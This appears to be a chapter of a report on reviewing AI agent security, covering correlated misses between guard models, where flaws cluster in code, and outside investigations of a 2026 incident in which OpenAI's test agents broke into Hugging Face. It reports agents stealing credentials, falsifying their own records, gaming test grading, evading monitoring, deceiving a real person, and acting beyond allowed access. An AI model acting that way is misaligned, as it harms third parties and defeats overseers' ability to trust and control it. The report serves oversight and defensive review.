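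An attacker can also keep trying until a message gets past every reviewer, which takes fewer attempts when the reviewers miss the same messages. Suppose two models check the office assistant's incoming email, each misses 10 per cent of hostile messages, and half of those misses are the same. Then 5 per cent of hostile messages get past both. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 20 on average to succeed once, compared with 10 against a single model. If the models' misses were independent of each other, 1 per cent would get past both, and the average would rise to 100. Even 100 attempts may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who can send email automatically, and the attacker can reuse a message that works.

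Attackers also choose their messages deliberately. In the second Gray Swan contest, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others too. The models in that contest were acting as agents, so the result may not carry over to guards. But it suggests that measuring how often two reviewing models make the same accidental mistakes could make the pair look safer than it is.

The office assistant's builder can get better evidence by recording what the assistant does. A log of outgoing mail, kept by code that the assistant can't change, shows whether the payroll file left the company, even if the assistant and every model that reviewed its work concluded that it hadn't. To prevent the leak, the builder would need to block any mail that would send such files somewhere they aren't allowed to go.

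## Where findings cluster in security-critical code

Reviewers don't have time to examine every part of an agent system equally closely, so they often start where earlier reviews found flaws, on the theory that security findings cluster. "Cluster" can mean that a few files hold most of the flaws, that a few kinds of mistake keep recurring, or that reviewers find the most flaws where they look hardest. Which of these is true affects where to look next. For example, the office assistant's builder should spend more of the review on its guards if they really contain more flaws than its other code, but should move on to other code if the guards only seem worse because every reviewer starts there.

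### Flaws by file in Mozilla and Windows

Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, mapped the known vulnerabilities in the code of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. Their program took each published security advisory, found the bug reports it cited, and searched the code history for the matching fixes. A component (a single file, or a source file together with its header file) counted as vulnerable if developers had changed it to fix a security flaw. By January 2007, 424 of the 10,452 components, or 4 per cent, had been changed for this reason.

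A low figure was almost inevitable because the advisories cited only 302 bug reports, and a few hundred fixes can't reach most of 10,452 components however they are distributed. The components that needed repeated fixes are better evidence of clustering. There were 132 with two or more advisories, and one had 14. If the same fixes had been distributed at random, perhaps 20 or 30 components would have had two or more.

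Follow-up data from Neuhaus and colleagues support a version of the belief that components with past vulnerabilities will probably have more, although they reject that belief as folklore. They point out that most of the vulnerable components, 292 of them, had only one advisory.

| Components in January 2007 | Number | Needed a security fix by 24 July | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier security fix | 424 | 81 | 19.1% |
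| Without one | 10,028 | 68 | 0.7% |

A component with a history of flaws was about 28 times as likely to need a fix in the next half year as one without. Starting with the 424 components that had such a history would have been sensible, but nearly half of the components that later needed fixing were not among them. Part of the difference may be because other researchers look more closely at components with published flaws, and part because large components have more room for flaws.

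One of Mozilla's four worst components was a guard that controls what a web page's JavaScript may do, and the other three also dealt with scripts. Flaws therefore clustered around the boundary between untrusted programs and the rest of the browser, both in the guard and in the code next to it. However, the study records where developers made each repair, and they may sometimes have strengthened the guard to compensate for a mistake elsewhere.

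A component's imports and function calls also helped predict whether it was vulnerable. Of 14 components that imported one particular header file, 13 had needed security fixes. A predictor based on imports and function calls identified about half of the vulnerable components, and about two-thirds of its predictions were right. Saarland University's project page lists ten components that the team expected to be vulnerable, five of which later needed fixes.

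Windows Vista was a harder case because Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, had only 66 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to study in more than 40 million lines of code. They tested whether the number of vulnerabilities in a binary (a compiled program file) rose with its size, its complexity and how often engineers had edited it. The highest correlations were 0.29 for edits and 0.28 for total lines of code. The researchers call these effects small.

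A correlation of 0.28 may understate how much size matters, because this kind of correlation can't get near 1 when almost every binary has no known vulnerability. If 5 per cent of the binaries were vulnerable, for example, the correlation would be only about 0.38 even if every vulnerable binary were larger than every clean one. A correlation of 0.28 would then mean that a randomly chosen vulnerable binary was larger than a randomly chosen clean one about 87 per cent of the time. Anyone comparing modules by their number of findings should therefore allow for size.

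Reviewing Vista's binaries by size and edit history alone would still have missed most of the vulnerable ones. Zimmermann and colleagues' models found only about a fifth of them, though at best about two-thirds of the binaries the models flagged were vulnerable.

*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) describes a broader rule that did better on Windows 8. It used crash records to estimate which binaries handle data from outside the system. Those binaries made up 48.4 per cent of the total and contained 94.6 per cent of the known vulnerabilities, about 19 times as many per binary as the rest. A reviewer could therefore leave the other half until later and miss few of the known flaws, though half of an operating system is still a lot to review. The difference may also be partly due to heavy use, since heavily used programs probably crash more often and get more scrutiny.

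### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

The closest evidence on agents' guard code comes from OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that IBM's researchers examined after their penetration tests. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the system they affected. They had done the same in February, when there were 190. The table shows the February figures and the advisories that arrived later.

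| Part of OpenClaw | By February | Added by 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway (connects the parts and authenticates them) | 40 (21%) | 81 (29%) |
| Message channels (receive messages and check the sender) | 35 (18%) | 84 (30%) |
| Command policy (decides which commands may run) | 46 (24%) | 31 (11%) |
| Tool dispatch (passes the model's requests to tools) | 40 (21%) | 29 (10%) |
| Container boundary (the sandbox) | 17 (9%) | 22 (8%) |
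| Plugins and skills | 7 (4%) | 21 (8%) |
| The model's context (everything it reads) | 5 (3%) | 6 (2%) |
| Three other parts | 0 | 6 (2%) |

In February, the command policy had more advisories than any other part. By April it had fallen to third and produced only 11 per cent of the new advisories. Reviewers may have found most of its flaws by then, or they may have moved on to other code. Suwansathit and colleagues note that more researchers had joined in the meantime, and the newcomers may have had other interests. A company that planned a year's reviews from the February ranking would have given too little time to the gateway and the message channels.

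Whether OpenClaw's findings cluster in security-critical code depends on which components count as security-critical. The command policy and the container boundary clearly do, and together they account for 25 per cent of the 470 findings. The gateway and the channels could also count, because the gateway authenticates connections and the channels check who sent a message. Including them raises the figure to 76 per cent, though both also do many other things.

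The choice of unit matters as much. The message channels are 15 separate adapters, one for each messaging platform. Together they have 119 advisories, or about eight each, while the command policy has 77. Counted per module, the command policy ranks far above the channels and second only to the gateway, which has 121.

The findings cluster differently when counted by cause. In the earlier set, 13 of the 35 advisories on message channels arose because an adapter decided whom to trust by a name that users can change. Different adapters repeated this mistake because each had its own code for checking senders. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared check would have prevented all 13. The developers had tested that the design worked without asking whether it was safe. One test for the Telegram adapter confirmed that it let in people on the approved list by username. When the maintainers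 fixed the flaw, they reversed the test so that it now confirms the opposite.

Some guard flaws also have no location in the code, because the guard doesn't exist yet. When the maintainers repaired a weakness in the sandbox's configuration, they added 691 lines and removed six, because the old code had passed the settings along without checking them. A reviewer can't calculate flaws per line for a check that nobody wrote. Similarly, when a filter is misplaced, the reviewer may record the flaw against the unguarded path rather than the filter.

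Ordinary bugs may be a poor guide to where security flaws are. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) counts bugs of every kind in software for building agents. The "intelligence" layer, which deals with the model, had the largest share at 25 per cent, while the action layer had 15 per cent. By contrast, far more of OpenClaw's security advisories concern running commands and tools than what the model reads. The two studies divide the software differently, so the comparison is rough, but a reviewer who relied on bug counts might spend too long on the model and too little on its tools.

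### The same kinds of mistake

The evidence that findings cluster by type is stronger, partly because it comes from many different programs. Trail of Bits' *246 Findings From our Smart Contract Audits* (2019) covers 23 audits the security company did of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The company sorted the findings into 22 categories and compared them with findings from 15 of its audits of other software. The last column gives the share of smart-contract findings in each category that were both severe and easy to exploit.

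| Category | Smart contracts | Other software | Severe and easy to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data validation | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Access control | 10% | 18% | 25% |

In ordinary software, flaws in data validation (rejecting bad input) and access control (refusing actions that a user isn't entitled to take) accounted for 71 per cent of the findings. These are also the two main jobs of an agent's guards. The flaws weren't necessarily in guard modules, because programmers write validation code wherever a program takes input.

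An access-control flaw was more than twice as likely as a data-validation flaw to be among the 27 worst. But data-validation flaws were so much more common that they made up roughly 10 of the 27, compared with 6 for access control. A reviewer who ranks categories only by how bad a typical flaw is would wrongly rank access control above data validation.

Trail of Bits also judged whether an automated tool could ever detect each finding. It thought tools could probably catch 21 of the 27 worst, but that almost half of all the findings could not be detected automatically. These are guesses about future tools from a company that sells audits and builds such tools, made before language models could review code. Surprisingly, contracts with better unit tests (small checks that developers write for their own code) didn't have fewer findings. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result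 fits the idea that developers test the paths they designed.

Similar classes of flaw are the most common in software built around language models. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common label was code injection, with 24 uses. In an injection flaw, text that a program should treat as data runs as code or a command. Five of the ten most common labels are forms of injection, and together they appear 95 times. An advisory can have several labels, so at most 32 per cent of the advisories involve these flaws. Of the 295 advisories, 35 concern packages that have nothing to do with language models.

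Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models, partly because people who write advisories have to choose labels from MITRE's list of software weaknesses. The team therefore relabelled 100 of the advisories using a list of risks specific to language-model applications. The most common category was supply chain, meaning risks from other people's components, with 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where the model has more authority than it needs, had 20, and prompt injection had 18. The same advisory can be an injection flaw on one list and a supply-chain risk on the other, so the most common type depends on which list is used.

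Most flaws in AI software don't involve the model. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) worked out how an attacker would exploit 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. The attack depended on something a language model did in only 41 of them. Four classes of injection and execution flaw accounted for 27 of the 41. In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written.

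With only 41 cases, the true share could be from half to almost four-fifths. The definition also makes injection likely, because a model produces text, and text damages another program mainly when that program executes or interprets it. Ma and colleagues took their components from a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, so the sample also reflects where the rewards were. The result still gives a reviewer a practical place to start. In the office assistant, that means listing every point where the model's output becomes a command, a database query or a web page, and checking what happens to the output there.

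IBM's penetration tests fit this pattern too, since most of what they found belonged to old classes.

### Where people have looked

Mozilla's recent experience shows how much the number of findings depends on the reviewer. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's account of two reviews by Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 scanned the browser first, and its scan led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. By comparison, Neuhaus's team had only 302 bug reports covering everything Mozilla had disclosed by January 2007.

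The second review of Firefox found 12 times as many vulnerabilities as the first. It used a stronger model, which may also have had more computing time or covered more of the code. Firefox itself can't have become 12 times as vulnerable between the reviews. If Mozilla had listed its riskiest files after the first scan, the list would have reflected what Opus 4.6 was able to find.

Academic research is also concentrated, mostly on what agents perceive. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 publications and kept 85 papers on agent security. About 66 per cent of these mainly concern what the agent perceives, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and only four (4.7 per cent) mainly concern the actions it takes, such as misusing a tool or escaping a sandbox. *A Survey of Agentic AI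 and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly finds that defences for the action stage are less mature than those for perception and reasoning.

The 14-fold gap is probably overstated. Hossain and colleagues gave each paper one primary type, so a paper in which a hostile email makes an agent run a program could count as perception even though the damage comes from the action. One reviewer did most of the sorting, although a second agreed closely on a sample of 15 papers. The team also used "prompt injection" as a search term, which would have favoured papers on that subject.

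Still, OpenClaw's advisories differ from the papers in what they cover. Only 2 per cent concern the model's context, while 39 per cent concern the command policy, tool dispatch and the container boundary. An advisory normally describes a flaw that someone can patch, and nobody can patch a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions, so that weakness may lead to hundreds of papers and hardly any advisories. The difference therefore does not show that researchers are studying the wrong part of the agent. Neither count is a fair sample of the risks, and a reviewer who relied on only one would neglect risks recorded in the other.

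### Eight findings in the guard

Suppose the office assistant has ten modules of 2,000 lines each, and one of them is the guard. Reviewers spend 100 hours on the system and report 20 findings, eight of them in the guard. If each finding were equally likely to fall in any module, the guard should have about two. The chance of eight or more is

Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 8 to 20,

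which is about 4 in 10,000. That applies if the company had named the guard before it saw the results. If it only noticed afterwards that some module had eight findings, any of the ten could have caught its eye, and the chance rises to about 4 in 1,000. Either way, luck is a poor explanation.

But the calculation assumes that the reviewers gave every module the same attention. If they spent 40 of their 100 hours on the guard, and findings are proportional to hours, we would expect eight findings there. The chance of at least eight is then 58 per cent, so the result is no evidence that the guard is worse than the other modules.

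Findings per line of code and findings per hour of review can give opposite answers about where findings cluster. Suppose the reviewers found three flaws in five hours on the module that connects the assistant to the mailbox, and nine in 55 hours across the other eight modules.

| | Findings | Lines | Hours | Per 1,000 lines | Per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 8 | 2,000 | 40 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
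| Mail connector | 3 | 2,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Other eight modules | 9 | 16,000 | 55 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The guard has the most findings per line of code, and the mail connector has the most per hour of review. The better measure depends on how thorough the review was. If the reviewers had found every flaw, findings per line would give the true density of flaws. If they had only skimmed the code, they would have found flaws in proportion to the amount they read, so findings per hour would be the better guide.

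Most reviews fall somewhere in between. A simple model for them is

*F* = *d* × *s* × (1 − 2^(−*h*/(*c* × *s*)))

where *F* is the number of findings, *d* the number of flaws per 1,000 lines, *s* the size in thousands of lines, *h* the hours spent, and *c* the hours it takes to find half the flaws in 1,000 lines. Say *c* is 10. The guard received 20 hours per 1,000 lines, so its reviewers should have found three-quarters of its flaws. The mail connector received 2.5 hours per 1,000 lines, which is enough to find about 16 per cent.

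| | Found | Estimated share found | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 8 | 75% | 11 | 3 |
| Mail connector | 3 | 16% | 19 | 16 |
| Other eight modules | 9 | 21% | 42 | 33 (about 4 each) |

On these figures, the guard started with about twice as many flaws per line as the other eight modules. But most of the guard's flaws are now known, so the next hours would be better spent on the mail connector. Because the connector's estimate depends on only three findings, a few more hours there should come before any large commitment.

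The value of *c* is invented, and a real company would have to measure it. It could plant known flaws and record how quickly reviewers find them, or look at how the rate of new findings falls over time. The model also assumes all flaws are equally easy to find, so it will underestimate how many remain if some are much harder to find than others.

Liu, Wang and Feng (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that add abilities to an agent. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent. The odds of having one were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for skills with instructions alone, though the paper reports this as 2.12 times as likely. If 20 per cent of the instruction-only skills were vulnerable, that odds ratio would imply about 35 per cent of those with scripts, or 1.7 times the rate. Skills with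 scripts also contain more material for a scanner to flag, so part of the difference may come from length rather than from scripts being especially risky.

### Planning a review

None of these studies measures whether agents' guard code has more flaws than the rest of the agent, after allowing for code size and review effort. The OpenClaw study comes closest, but its figures are raw counts from a period when the number of people looking for flaws was growing quickly. The claim that guards deserve most of the review because flaws cluster there is therefore a guess. A better reason to review guards carefully is that a flaw in a guard exposes everything the guard protects.

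The older studies support starting with code that handles untrusted data, based on evidence from Mozilla's scripting components and the Windows 8 binaries in crash records. In the office assistant, that would mean starting with the code that reads emails, invitations, shared files and web pages, and the guards on those paths.

Knowing that findings cluster by type is most useful just after a reviewer has found something. A mistake in one of OpenClaw's adapters was a strong reason to look for it in the other 14, and checking for a known mistake takes much less time than searching for an unknown one. Once the first report arrives, a builder can check the rest without outside help. Reporting the 13 advisories under one cause, the lack of a shared check, would also keep the builder from concluding that message channels are uniquely bad.

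Reviewers should record their hours for every module, including those where they found nothing. In the example, reviewers made two findings per ten hours on average. At that rate, 20 hours of review should produce about four findings in a module. The chance of finding none is only about 2 per cent, so a clean result is reassuring. A module reviewed for two hours would come out clean about two-thirds of the time, but a typical report would list both modules as having no findings.

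It would also be sensible to reserve some hours, perhaps a tenth, for modules chosen at random. Otherwise the company will keep sending reviewers back to wherever the last ones found flaws, and the new findings will seem to confirm that it chose the right place. Random reviews will often find nothing, but if ten hours on randomly chosen modules turn up as many flaws as ten hours on the guard, the company's view of which code is risky mostly reflects where it sent reviewers before.

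## Outside investigators inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI then let three researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. Their investigation is a good test of how independent a reviewer can be, even though it was not a red-team exercise. The researchers depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they read, because only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had written and done in July. By contrast, when CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI had already released it, so the testers could have reached it without special access.

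### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data, according to a technical report by OpenAI. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. By then, Hugging Face had kept the agents out for a week.

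OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June responders traced another alert to a hacking test in which agents were exchanging messages, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests two days later.

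Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The incident is the best evidence so far that builders can notice a weakness and underrate it. But leniency may not be the only reason, since each team may have seen only part of the problem. OpenAI says that incidents like this don't fit neatly into either safety or security, and that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board.

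### What the investigators could examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood went to OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They could read the agents' logs only in the offices, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, and had to ask OpenAI for any further data. They couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers' access to that model too.

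The formal scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later, so they studied about one week of an episode that lasted roughly two months. Their seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, and how they behaved. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, and whether its planned fixes would work.

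Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that the investigation had arguably missed the most important events. He thinks the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has dealt with it.

The National Academies distinguish between technical, managerial and financial independence. The researchers had high technical independence, because they had no part in building the models and formed their own understanding of the attack. They had little managerial independence, because OpenAI set the dates and supplied the data. Financially, METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis and valued that use at about $400,000.

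OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. In return, the researchers could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report saying so, and they stated that it hadn't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a similar statement. Such a statement is a good way to warn readers about a gap without revealing a secret, but it can't cover information the reviewers never received.

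Dependence on access can soften a report even without redaction. METR says in a footnote that it needs good working relationships with companies and was conscious of the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. It admits that this affected its judgement while drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell how much milder this made the report.

### How more data changed the findings

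On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts of agent reasoning and actions. It had selected them by searching for known signs of the intrusion, so they were likely to show what OpenAI already knew. METR proposed a broader set on 3 August but offered to continue without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI at first chose that option because collecting more transcripts would take time.

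On the second visit, the researchers measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR believes it traced 99 to the agents that wrote them.

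One miss in 100 is compatible with a true gap of up to about 5 per cent. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check also can't reveal anything missing from both. Any reviewer in this position could still copy the technique. Someone investigating the office assistant could pick 100 sent emails at random from the mail server, then look for each one in the logs the builder provided.

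The researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. Ajeya Cotra of METR told The New York Times that the team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have lacked both findings. OpenAI deserves credit for widening the access, and METR's intention to publish the gap may have given it a reason to do so, but the decision was still OpenAI's.

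### What each report adds

METR and OpenAI both published on 26 August, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand. The table compares their accounts.

| | METR (91 pages) | OpenAI (38 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 7 to 13 July | May to July |
| Agents involved | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack | No count |
| Purpose of the attack | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | To find solutions to the test |
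| Falsified records | Found in about 7% of transcripts | No effect seen on the logs that graders and monitors receive |
| Origins in training | Outside the scope | Cheating became more common during training |
| OpenAI's response | Outside the scope | Missed signals, containment and planned fixes |

The disagreement over the agents' purpose matters for prevention. In these tests, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. METR found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the text without the break-in. However, they expected the grading system to check their records and reject text obtained that way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the grading. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the text. Keeping test solutions off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but not the one METR found.

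The two accounts of falsified records also seem to conflict. METR counted at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made a command appear to return something it hadn't. All the cases it saw were small tests. Both organisations could be right if the logs accurately recorded a false result, or if OpenAI was referring to different logs, but neither organisation explains the difference. Until one of them does, it isn't safe to assume that a complete log of an agent's actions is accurate.

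OpenAI's account is stronger where the evidence covers every test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This supports METR's view that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. METR had only the test designers' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of tasks were impossible.

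METR also searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person. It found that between three and six briefly considered it, but none did. Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI stresses that some agents refused to take part. Both statements are accurate, but OpenAI's alone doesn't show how rare refusal was.

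### Help from a credulous model

The 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read. If each had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them, and many were several times longer. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

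METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The New York Times that it was "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysing model didn't clearly report that this was deceptive. When the researchers had another copy of the model review the case, its review suggested that the first copy may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

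The researchers checked what they could by hand, but took a long time to notice some errors. They also couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific sign of it. As with models that review code, running the reviewer in a new session doesn't make it independent of the model under review. The researchers were outsiders, but OpenAI's own model selected and summarised most of what they saw. Having another developer's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts would show how much that affected the report, if OpenAI gave it access.

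### The October review

In June, before the attack, METR (2026) argued that outsiders need deep access to a company's systems to find out whether its models are merely getting better at evading its monitoring. METR and Redwood tried such an arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. They published a summary on 22 October. The review's terms, as reported in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, differed from those of the August investigation.

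| | Investigation of the attack | Review of the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Three | Two |
| Time | Six days on site | Three weeks |
| Access | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| Public account | 91-page report | Broad summary of a 61-page report to OpenAI |
| Redactions | Researchers could say whether anything important was missing | Researchers couldn't independently disclose redactions |
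| Fixes | Outside the scope | OpenAI reported fixes, which the researchers hadn't verified |

The researchers saw more of OpenAI's systems in this review but could tell the public less about them. Two cases are too few to show that companies will always demand secrecy in return for access, and METR and Redwood expect future reviews to be more open. But companies have a reason to resist this openness, because they worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

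OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The researchers hadn't retested them, so outsiders have only the company's word for this, as with the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. In its August report, OpenAI also says its expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR and Redwood can't confirm this from their review, because they assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July or earlier.

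### When reviewers lose control of a test

Outside testers also had accidents that summer. For a simulated hacking exercise, UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. According to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve malicious code. The Next Web reports that no real-world harm resulted.

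One run can include several unsanctioned actions, so these figures don't mean that agents misbehaved in 16 per cent of runs. They also don't show that one model is worse than the other unless both had a similar number of runs.

OpenAI (2026) reports that the exercise began on 25 July and that UK AISI's own security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute's staff contained the activity within about an hour of the alert and told OpenAI on 3 August. The institute thinks its instructions may have contributed to the incident, because it had named the systems that were off limits but hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet.

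Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, told the models they had no internet access, but an error in its test environment had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match that of a real website, so a model attacked the real site and used credentials it found there. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't say who first noticed the intrusion or how long the connection had been open. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

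In all three cases, including OpenAI's own, people had lowered a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability and relied on the test's boundaries to contain it. The outside testers made a similar assumption, even though they were separate from the builder. A company that hires a reviewer to attack its agent should therefore ask who has tested the reviewer's environment. UK AISI's experience also shows the value of monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions.

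### Pledges and laws

All of these reviews depended on OpenAI's consent. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Anthropic made a similar pledge that month. In November, OpenAI reached an agreement with four outside organisations. The agreement restricts Apollo Research's contact with employees.

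Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Legislators have also taken up the issue in Illinois, with the bill SB 315, and in Congress, where the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a framework for independent oversight. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The New York Times that companies should be required to report such incidents, which they now do voluntarily.

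Requiring AI developers to hire an outside auditor wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI could have met that requirement with the August investigation, in which the outsiders had no right to judge its safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, points out that outside experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite similar concerns about intellectual property. A useful law for AI developers would let the reviewer choose which dates and records to examine, publish what was missing, and come back to test the fixes.
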